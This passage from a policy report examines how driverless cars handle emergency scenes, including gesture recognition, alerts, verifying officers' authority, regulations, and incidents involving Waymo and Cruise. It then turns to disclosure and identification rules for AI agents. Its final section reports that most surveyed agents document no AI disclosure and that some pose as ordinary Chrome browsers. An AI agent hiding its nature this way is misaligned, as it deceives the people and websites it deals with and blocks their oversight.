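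These scores are for overlapping clips, not whole gestures, so a car that misreads one clip can try again about a quarter of a second later. After a change of command, the software identified the new command within ten attempts 98.8% of the time. Ten attempts take about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 25 miles per hour covers 30 meters. The average delay was only 0.15 seconds, but this excludes the time the car needs to process the video, plan and brake.

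The software's error rate fell from 6.7% to 3.2% when it gave only the 90% of answers it was most confident about. In the other 10% of cases, the safest choice seems to be for the car to slow down while it asks remote staff for help.

Poor light is a bigger problem, and many crashes and fires happen at night. When Li and colleagues artificially darkened parts of three test videos, the average score across the commands, which counts both missed and false detections, was 81%, compared with 92% on the full test. The comparison is rough because the two sets of videos differ.

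The recordings are another weakness. The 2025 survey found only one public dataset of police gestures, with 21 videos of people imitating the eight Chinese commands, some of them indoors or on a pavement. Li and colleagues may have used the same videos, since the gestures and resolution match. *Gesture Matters* (2026), a study of pedestrians' gestures, mentions another police dataset, TCG, which records body positions in three dimensions. Good results on acted gestures are weak evidence that a car will recognize the signals of a firefighter in a heavy coat who is swinging a flashlight.

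Officers direct traffic with a short list of official gestures. The French transport ministry's infrastructure department, DGITM (2022), noted that these gestures are relatively well defined, whereas most other traffic hazards are hard to standardize. The gestures vary between countries, so a company has to collect new recordings and test again when it expands abroad. It also has to account for people who direct traffic without having learned the official gestures.

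### Digital alerts from emergency vehicles

An emergency vehicle can also transmit its position, speed and direction, and whether it has parked at a scene. It can send this alert directly to nearby vehicles by short-range radio, or over the mobile network to a server that passes it on. The server can warn a whole fleet, but only the radio works when the mobile network is unavailable.

Alerts mainly give cars more time to respond. When an ambulance approaches at 50 miles per hour, a stationary car that first detects the siren at 100 meters has less than five seconds to make way. An alert at 500 meters would give it about 22 seconds. Alerts can also reach a car before it turns into a blocked street, when it can still easily avoid the scene.

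Transmitted alerts can't replace the other signals. A satellite position may be off by several meters, enough to show an ambulance in the wrong lane. An alert that a fire engine has parked doesn't show whether the crew wants the car to wait, pass or turn back. Some responders, such as volunteers who arrive in private cars, will have no transmitter, so a driverless car can't assume the road ahead is clear just because it has received no alert.

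According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China and India have announced that they will require new vehicles to have a radio system of this kind, called Cellular-V2X, and Europe is moving towards regulation. Radios in new cars will help only if emergency services fit transmitters to the fire engines and ambulances they already own.

In the meantime, the Texas Department of Transportation suggests that cities take the simpler step of asking companies to monitor the social media accounts of local emergency services for words such as "crash" and "fire". This costs almost nothing, but it depends on somebody finding time to post. The department also suggests temporary geofences for serious or long incidents where people may direct traffic or drivers may have to break the normal rules, for example by using the shoulder. This is prudent because cars may not understand hand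 signals, but it won't help in the first few minutes after a crash.

In comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asked regulators to consider ways for local authorities to send companies temporary restrictions and the rules for school and construction zones.

### Whose wave or shout counts

The law lets police officers and some other people direct traffic. In Britain, companies have been able to apply since spring 2026 to run commercial pilots with no safety driver. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) says the cars must follow directions from "authorised persons", who include the emergency services, highway traffic officers, vehicle inspectors, Border Force and traffic operatives at roadworks.

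A car's cameras can detect a uniform, a marked vehicle or a high-visibility jacket, but not legal authority, and cyclists and delivery workers wear those jackets too. The British guidance also defines a "road safety agent" as a person "engaged in directing traffic, enforcing traffic laws, and/or responding to traffic incidents". Read literally, this would cover a passer-by waving cars around a crash, because it describes what people are doing, whatever their legal status. That may be more useful for software, because a camera can detect what someone is doing more easily than who they are.

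False signs or instructions can mislead an agent. How much proof it needs should therefore depend on how much harm it could do by obeying. A reasonable set of rules might look like this:

| Order | From an apparent official | From anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or stay still | Obey | Obey for the moment and alert remote staff |
| Slow down or leave more room | Obey | Obey |
| Turn back by a legal route | Obey | Slow down and ask remote staff |
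| Break a traffic rule, such as passing a red light | Obey slowly if the gesture is clear | Wait for remote staff to agree |
| Hand over manual control | Wait for staff to check the person's identity | Refuse |

A car that obeys "stop" from anyone exposes its riders to the same risk as a public stop button does, so remote staff should release the car once they have looked at the scene and found no danger.

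### Checking an officer's identity

When a caller asks Waymo's staff for manual mode, the quickest way to check the caller's identity is probably to look through the car's cameras for a uniform and a patrol car, then ask the caller to raise an arm to confirm that they are the person on camera. If the cameras are damaged or smoke blocks the view, staff could phone the local dispatch center on a number they already have and ask whether it has an officer at that location. Asking for a badge number is weaker unless the company can check the number.

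Calling the dispatch center takes time and may fail when its lines are busy. A company could agree on a procedure with each agency beforehand, including what its staff will do if nobody can confirm the officer's identity. If lives are at risk and the request is plausible, it seems better to release the car and keep a recording than to leave it blocking an ambulance.

Officers also take on some risk, because under the British guidance an authorized person who takes manual control is liable for the vehicle's movements until someone else takes over. Before handing the car to a colleague, the officer should verify that the colleague is authorized, and there is a set procedure for returning it to the self-driving system. Holding a driver responsible for careless driving is fair, but an officer who has never driven that model may hesitate to move it, so the company should explain the handover during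 the call.

The guidance also suggests that emergency services tell companies about special circumstances, such as officers on horseback and protection units. These are good cases to test because a system that looks for someone standing beside a marked car could easily miss them.

### When a bystander gives an urgent order

Suppose a woman runs towards a driverless taxi, waving both arms, because the road has collapsed just over the hill. She has no authority, but any sensible human driver would stop and listen.

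Human drivers respond to gestures from people without authority. *Gesture Matters* cites a study in Qatar in which drivers gave way 2.8 times as often when pedestrians gestured to them. Software has less data for learning pedestrians' gestures than for learning police officers' gestures, because researchers have few recordings of real pedestrians gesturing, though Brand and Schmitz recently published some.

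The taxi should stop for the woman, as it would for anybody in its path, and treat her waving as a reason to wait before setting off again. Remote staff should then speak to her through the car. They can check what she tells them against the cameras, other cars nearby or a call to 911, so they don't need to know who she is. A bystander's request can count if it makes sense, even without the authority that an official's order carries.

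Orders to move are more difficult. If a man shouts that the car is on someone's foot and must reverse, he may be right, and he can probably see more than the cameras can. He may also have missed a second person behind the car. Staff should ask him exactly where the injured person is and whether the way is clear, then move the car very slowly while he watches, stopping if he shouts. If his account doesn't match what they can see, the car should stay still until someone else has looked. This takes longer than obeying him at once, but an unchecked movement can cause serious harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

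### What the rules require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The text for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026.

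Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft of the second text, quotes a duty to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task. An officer waving traffic to a halt is surely relevant, but this general duty doesn't specify how often the car must respond correctly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the company's safety processes, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests.

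GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarizes a proposed passage that would require an automated driving system to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents. The instructions could be, for example, to pull over, give way, move out of the way, avoid a particular road or stay still after a collision. They may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs.

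The same passage lets manufacturers meet this duty by other means, such as having remote staff step in or letting the official drive. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a later proposal, which adds that switching off the self-driving system to allow this is an appropriate response. A company could apparently satisfy the guidance with a car that detects an officer, stops and calls for help, even if it can't interpret gestures. That is safer than guessing what a gesture means, but it again means waiting for remote staff. The guidance is only explanatory and creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a summary of a draft.

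Britain's pilot scheme draws on the draft UN rules but says more directly that cars must be able to "receive and understand" the signals that authorized people commonly use, which could include blue lights, sirens and hand signals. Government experts review the company's evidence before the car goes on the road. The guidance sets no error rate. It advises emergency services to ask each company how its cars will react to their vehicles.

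The United States voted for the global rules, but they don't directly bind companies there. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency began work in March on its own performance requirements, which must be objective and testable. They could include a measurable standard for hand signals, including at night and in rain.

### Whether the machine or the responder should adapt

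One view is that driverless cars must respond correctly to the signals people already use, and that the companies should pay to record these signals, train the software and test it in every country where they operate, because they chose to put the cars on public roads. This approach also protects people with no equipment, such as a nurse who stops at a crash. But people at the scene would suffer from the cars' remaining mistakes, and current research suggests there would be quite a few, especially in the dark.

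The opposing view is that responders should carry something a machine can read reliably, such as a radio beacon or a coded sign. A beacon works through smoke, and a digitally signed message can show who sent it, unlike a wave of the hand. But public agencies would have to pay for the equipment. If each of the nearly 2,800 law enforcement agencies in Texas bought ten beacons at a hypothetical $500 each, the total would be $14 million, not including beacons for fire departments or replacement batteries. Officers would also have to remember to switch the beacon on during an emergency. If an officer forgot and a car drove into the scene, the company operating it could blame the officer.

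Every car should at least have to recognize human signals, and digital signals should be an addition. The best place for a digital transmitter is probably the emergency vehicle, where it could come on automatically with the flashing lights, so nobody would have to remember to activate it. Agencies would also need fewer transmitters than if every officer carried one. For people on foot, the stop sign on a pole that road workers already use is a cheap compromise, since drivers can read it and cameras can detect it.

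## How the arrangements for driverless cars worked in real emergencies

Since 2022, encounters between driverless cars and emergency crews have gone wrong in several ways. Cars have failed to recognize the emergency, or have recognized it and still done the wrong thing. Some have not stayed stopped. In other cases the company did not answer the phone, or nobody was able to move the car. Some of these failures are much more common than others.

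### San Francisco's complaints in 2022 and 2023

By January 2023, people in San Francisco had called 911 about driverless cars so often that the county's transportation authority asked the state not to let Waymo run a citywide commercial service. According to the California State Assembly, the cars had blocked lanes for anywhere from a few minutes to hours.

In August 2023, city officials took their complaints to a hearing of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The City and County of San Francisco's slides for the hearing, *CPUC Status Conference* (2023), count almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began, and about 50 written fire department reports of interference in 2023. A news report quoted in RallyPoint's *San Francisco has lots of self-driving cars. They're driving first responders nuts* (2023) gives a similar total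 of 55 in six months. Cars had driven through yellow emergency tape, blocked fire station driveways and failed to move for crews.

Most of these were failures of recognition or behavior, but contact with the companies also went badly. The city complained that a firefighter who could have directed a human driver with eye contact or a gesture had to go through the company's customer service, remote advisors and field staff. An officer directing traffic can't safely leave an intersection to discuss one car with a remote advisor. Both companies cited errors by their own advisors when they reviewed sample incidents.

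The commission let Cruise and Waymo expand over the objections of the fire chief, who had repeatedly said the cars weren't ready (Kerr, 2023). Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck. At that time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company's driverless service in the state ended as a result.

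Austin had problems similar to San Francisco's. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes internal emails in which the city's responders reported near misses and worked out how to get the cars off the road.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind.

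*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the fullest account. Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of nearly two stops per car. If most of those stops were at dark signals, there was about one stop for every four or five signals the cars crossed. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

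Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged under three and a half minutes, but the dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day.

The calls overlapped with two emergencies early that evening. The times below come from the SFMTA's filing, except the mayor's text, which Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports.

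| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff ask Waymo's hotline to move the car |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:37 | The city repeats the message |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo that is blocking Grant Avenue and another fire crew |
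| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 | City staff call again to ask when help will reach the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In a third case, a Waymo blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it instead of doing their own jobs.

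Waymo stopped offering rides, but its stuck cars were still on the streets, so the city received the most reports after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. One city transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

The main failures were in reaching Waymo and removing its cars. The cars had generally recognized the dark traffic signals, and one car pausing to check would have been harmless. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its hotline responses, so the event that prompted the emergency calls also occupied the staff who should have answered them.

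On June 8, 2025, the city sent messages asking companies to keep their cars out of certain areas. Dispatchers then spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted its chief executive. This is a poor backup for a hotline, partly because most cities probably don't have the chief executive's number.

At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized and described changes to its software, more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. It also agreed that the city's responders were removing too many of its cars. It would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. City supervisors were not convinced, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Without that information,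 they couldn't judge whether the hotline would work better in the next emergency.

### The Austin shooting

The day before that hearing, a gunman killed people at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo on its way to pick up a rider nearby ended up across the road in front of an ambulance, the company and local officials confirmed in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Waymo said the car was making a U-turn to clear the way. A bystander's video shows it inching forward while the ambulance waits.

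The ambulance driver took another route. A police officer apparently spoke to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove the car into a parking garage. This took less than two minutes from the officer's arrival, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Other medics had reached the scene within 57 seconds, and the head of the ambulance service said he didn't believe the car had affected the response, CBS News reported.

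The car did not behave as it should have, but contact and removal worked about as well as anyone could expect. Taken alone, this would be fairly encouraging.

A less famous incident a few minutes later was more worrying. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. A fire department battalion chief told a council hearing that police and firefighters signaled the cars by hand to keep going south for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The Austin Chronicle reports that the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

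The cars either didn't recognize the hand signals or didn't act on them, even when several uniformed people gave them at once. One officer can drive one car away in two minutes, but moving a row of five would take five people or much longer.

### The Dallas gas explosion

On May 28, 2026, a gas explosion and fire destroyed much of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas and killed three people. Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found a Waymo in the road as fire trucks were on their way and eventually drove it aside, according to Audacy's *Dallas County deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks*.

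Body camera video shows Banda shouting at the car, grabbing the steering wheel, then pressing a button for rider support and waiting more than a minute for an answer. He explained that there was a fire around the corner, and the Waymo employee described the problem as "a minor issue". He waited another two minutes and eight seconds for manual control, according to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) attributes part of that delay to a request for his identification.

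Emergency contact was the weakest part of the arrangements. California's 30-second limit would have shortened the wait for an answer, but most of the delay came after somebody had answered. The employee didn't grasp how urgent the request was, even though the car had cameras and was a short distance from a five-alarm fire.

It is less clear whether the car delayed any firefighters. Bensley, in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, says it delayed them for over three minutes. Waymo told KERA News (2026) that the car was completing a three-point turn, the street stayed clear and other vehicles passed freely. Both accounts may be partly right, since a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. The three and a half minutes are good evidence of how long an official needed to get control of the car, but weaker evidence of any delay in reaching the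 fire.

### The federal letter of July 2026

Officials from San Francisco and Austin had already told the federal regulator, NHTSA, in a meeting that Waymo's cars were getting worse. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, described "backsliding" on problems that Waymo had previously improved, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, which is based on a recording of the meeting. Waymo replied that it valued the feedback and had trained more than 35,000 responders, according to AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*.

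On July 8, six weeks after the Dallas explosion, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation it will meet.

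Morrison also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and for a large fleet, Morrison is right. One driver might come across a serious fire once in several years, but a company with hundreds of cars in a city should expect its fleet to come across one regularly.

NHTSA told the companies that it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It threatened enforcement in general terms, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* points out that the agency specified no penalties. NHTSA didn't ask for public answers, and neither it nor the companies seem to have published an account of what they discussed, so a fire chief would have to ask Waymo or Zoox what they promised.

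NHTSA has since done more about a related problem, Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. By then Waymo was running more cars and people were watching them more closely, so the count alone doesn't prove that the fix did nothing.

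In at least one case, better software might not have helped. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 because a remote assistant had wrongly told the car it could.

### Road crews and a police traffic break

The latest incidents were on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, two Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, weaving across the lanes to slow everyone down. A Waymo tried to pass them, and when an officer swerved in front of it, the car tried to get around him, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026).

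These were failures of recognition and behavior. A traffic break is difficult for a driverless car because the officers give their instruction by how they drive rather than with a gesture or a sign. Human drivers may never have seen one either, but most would hesitate to overtake a police car that keeps swerving in front of them.

On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving without a human driver on any freeway in the state, calling these operations an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV cited the cars' repeated entry into construction zones, where people work on foot, and said similar incidents had occurred on May 18.

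Waymo had already tried to fix this after the May incidents. It recalled its software and kept its cars off freeways for about two months, then returned with an update that included "advanced scene recognition". Its federal recall report in June said its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. The DMV concluded that these measures had not been enough.

Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, so the order affected all five areas where it had offered the service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles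 and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The order also shows that the April 2026 rules let the DMV forbid the one kind of driving that has gone wrong and leave the rest of the service running. In 2023, the DMV had to choose between persuading Cruise and shutting it down.

### The companies' side

Waymo's best argument is its crash record. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Nationally, driverless car companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths, according to the State Assembly's June 2026 paper. If Waymo's percentages are even roughly right, its cars have prevented many injuries, a large benefit to weigh against some delayed ambulances.

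Some comparisons that favor the companies are much weaker. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 vehicle crashes in 2024, and the city recorded only two involving a self-driving car. There were very few self-driving cars, so the low count is little evidence of how safe each one was.

A crash rate also doesn't measure whether cars get in the way. A taxi that stops in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes has not crashed, and its cautious driving may lower its company's crash rate. The public doesn't have to accept such obstruction to get safer driving, because Waymo could answer its phone faster without making its cars more likely to hit someone.

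The companies can fairly point out that police officers drove the cars away in Austin and Dallas, and that another officer moved one from a Nashville intersection. Jay Blazek Crossley, an Austin transport campaigner, noted that four years earlier no system had let a police officer get in and do this. Most trips also have none of these problems, though nobody knows the exact share.

### Why nobody knows the failure rate

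The public can't calculate the rate at which driverless cars obstruct emergency crews, because it has neither the number of obstructions nor the number of emergencies the cars encountered.

Cities' counts of obstructions are much too low. San Francisco identified 42 incidents on the afternoon and evening of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The 42 incidents were fewer than the cars that people had to retrieve, and far fewer than the 1,593 long stops. Dispatchers and firefighters were too busy to write reports about taxis. Austin's public list had 230 entries between 2023 and March 2026, according to the Tribune's story as reprinted by Dallas Weekly, but it mixes collisions and near misses with blocked traffic and ignored police directions.

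The number of emergency scenes a fleet passes matters as much as the number it obstructs. Suppose that a fleet passes 1,000 scenes in a month and obstructs 10 of them. The fleet then doubles, passes 2,000 scenes and obstructs 15. Obstructions have risen by 50%, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Fleet growth could partly explain the "backsliding" that officials described to NHTSA, although it wouldn't explain so well why they also mentioned kinds of behavior that they hadn't seen for some time.

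California's new immobilization reports will improve the first number. The company must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or was interfering with an emergency scene, the road's speed limit, and what the company tried first. It must also report whether several of its cars were stuck at once, which should reveal the next fleet failure without anyone having to rely on a mayor's text messages.

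But the reports cover only cars that can't continue until a person drives or retrieves them. The table applies this test to the cases above as if they had all happened in California under the current rules.

| Event | Reportable as an immobilization? |
|---|---|
| The 63 cars that people retrieved in the blackout | Yes |
| About 1,530 other long stops in the blackout | No, because the cars drove on |
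| Cars stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin | Probably not, because they moved after remote staff stepped in |
| Single cars that officers moved in Austin and Dallas | Arguable, because Waymo says both were in the middle of a turn |
| The car that tried to pass the traffic break | No, because it wasn't stuck |

The reports will therefore cover the worst breakdowns but miss most of the hesitation that responders complain about. The DMV could capture much of it by requiring a report whenever a car stops for more than two minutes near an emergency. Waymo can evidently measure such stops, since it supplied the figure of 1,593.

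The reports will also be less useful to cities if companies can keep them confidential. In February 2026, San Francisco still couldn't see the detailed blackout data that Waymo had given the CPUC, because Waymo claimed it was confidential. The city asked the CPUC to reject such claims for data about stops on public roads. Its case is strong, because anyone on the pavement could have watched the cars stop.

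### Notices of noncompliance

In California, a human driver who doesn't give way to an emergency vehicle has to pay $490 and gets a point on their driver's license. A driverless car has no driver's license, so AB 1777, the law behind the 30-second rule, also lets police officers issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance."

The State Assembly's paper says officers could issue these notices from January 1, 2026. The DMV, which receives them, gives the date as July 1, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The later date is more likely to be right, since it matches the start of the law's other requirements.

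On the notice, the officer writes down the alleged violation, the license plate, the date, time and place, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The notice goes where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury and asked for a priority review. The DMV can request video, along with data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

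The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on the company to hand over a complaint against itself. The Assembly's paper adds that it isn't clear how an officer could check that the notice arrived. The officer could send the DMV a photograph of the notice in about a minute.

There is also no set penalty. The DMV reviews each notice and decides what the company must fix. It can restrict or suspend the permit if the company can't correct the problem or keeps breaking the rules. Separate penalties for obstructing emergency crews will begin in 2028 under SB 1246.

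The lack of a fine may matter less than it seems. Austin's school district issued Waymo 25 tickets for passing school buses between August 2025 and March 2026. The company paid each one on time, but its cars kept passing school buses. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A fine that would annoy a driver is trivial for a company of Waymo's size, but when Waymo lost the use of freeways, it also lost airport trips from San Francisco. The notices will be useful mainly if they give the DMV enough evidence to impose restrictions like that one sooner.

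### Which promises held

At the 2023 hearing, San Francisco's officials said they were most worried about the gap between "aspirational statements in plans & actual performance on the street". Waymo, whose record is by far the best documented, has nearly met some of its promises but fallen far short of others.

| What the company's plan offers | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An official can take manual control and drive the car away | Officers did so in Austin and Dallas, once staff had released the car | Held, though Dallas took three and a half minutes |
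| The car stays put while an official takes over | Neither car drove off from the officer | Held, but in very few cases |
| A hotline reaches trained staff at any hour | Dispatchers waited on hold in June and December 2025 | Failed when many people called |
| Roadside staff come and move the car | An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout | Failed when many cars were stuck |
| The car recognizes responders and follows their instructions | Cars didn't respond to hand signals in Austin or to the traffic break on Interstate 280 | Unreliable |

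The instructions for taking over a car are the most dependable part of the plan, and companies deserve credit for them. But they are for use after something else has gone wrong, and following them takes an officer away from the emergency. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones suggests that the cars' recognition will not improve quickly enough to make the instructions unnecessary.

The second failure of Waymo's hotline was the easiest failure in this record to prevent, because a company can fix a hotline with staff, planning and a live map of its stopped cars, without any advance in AI. Waymo knew after June 2025 that its line could fail during a city emergency, and six months later it failed again on a larger scale.

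## Software agents that strangers meet by phone, message and website

A software agent may be only a voice on the phone or a name at the end of an email, whereas a stuck robotaxi is in a known street and usually has its company's name on the side. Suppose a caller cancels a patient's appointment at a dental clinic, but the patient turns up the next day anyway. The receptionist then has much the same questions as the firefighter at the hydrant: whether the caller was an AI agent, who runs it, and how to stop the calls and undo the mistake.

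### What Europe requires an agent to disclose

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, but didn't change the substance of this duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

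The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 of the EU AI Act to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or buy things. Such an agent must tell both its user and the other people it deals with, such as a receptionist, that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will meet must design the agent to disclose this whenever the agent is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

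The part of the guidelines about naming the person behind the agent would help outsiders most, but it has the weakest legal basis. Article 50 itself only requires that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article more narrowly.

On the phone, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI, because a distinctive tone alone isn't enough. An email can have a label at the top. A notice in the terms and conditions doesn't count, nor does a hidden watermark or the word "assistant", which could also describe a human. The agent must also say what it is when asked, so the best thing a receptionist can do is ask, "Are you an AI, and who are you calling for?"

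The duty doesn't apply where the AI is obvious, or to systems the law authorizes for investigating crimes. It also doesn't apply if a person properly reviews an AI-written message and sends it. Anyone may complain to the national authority, which can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if the complaint doesn't identify the caller, the authority has little information to act on.

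### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule that an agent must disclose that it is AI. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the robocall law, so existing robocall restrictions apply to them. Later that year, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI during the call, but the rule was still unsettled in 2026, according to CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill in Congress that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person.

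Several states have their own laws. Maine's took effect in September 2025 and requires disclosure when a chatbot could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. Utah requires sellers to disclose that they use AI if the consumer asks, unless they have already done so clearly. It also requires members of state-regulated professions to disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions, according to DLA Piper (2026). California and New Jersey also have broad chatbot laws. Washington's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers only AI companions, not customer service bots, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

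The laws in Maine and Utah mainly protect consumers who deal with a business's AI, but at the dental clinic, a customer's agent called the business. Utah's rule for sellers wouldn't apply to that call, because the patient is not a seller and the receptionist is not a consumer. These laws give little protection to people who answer phones for a living, who will probably deal with many such agents.

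State rules also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's legislators that their proposed AI Transparency Act was "unfixable", according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*.

### What companies document about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using information available up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI. Platforms for building agents generally left disclosure to the businesses that used them.

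Staufer and colleagues read public documents and wrote to the developers, but they didn't test how the agents behave. Some of the 21 agents may disclose that they are AI even though no document mentions it. The survey also came seven months before Article 50 began to apply, so it can't show whether companies now comply.

Website owners also struggle to recognize agents. A program that visits a website normally sends a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program. Only seven of the 30 agents had stable, published strings and published ranges of internet addresses, which together let a website check where a visit came from. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like ordinary people browsing.

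Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet, a Perplexity browser that can act for its user, didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues more generally that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant", so it need not follow website rules written for automated programs. The comparison is partly fair, since a shop doesn't ask human assistants whom they work for. But a shop can see a human assistant and ask them to leave, whereas a website may not notice an agent that looks like Chrome.

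### Giving each agent an ID

A disclosure such as "I am an AI" answers only the first of the receptionist's questions. To trace an agent, people also need an identifier for it. Chan (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of a system, such as one chat session, have its own ID, much as each Boeing 747 does. Chan considered IDs most justified where a system makes payments or contacts real people.

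*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier as a value that every agent in a given setting has and no two agents share. Anything less is a "partial identifier", such as the name of the underlying AI model, which only narrows the search. Nearly all the agents in the index ran on models from three families, so the receptionist who learns that a caller runs on GPT still knows almost nothing about whom to contact.

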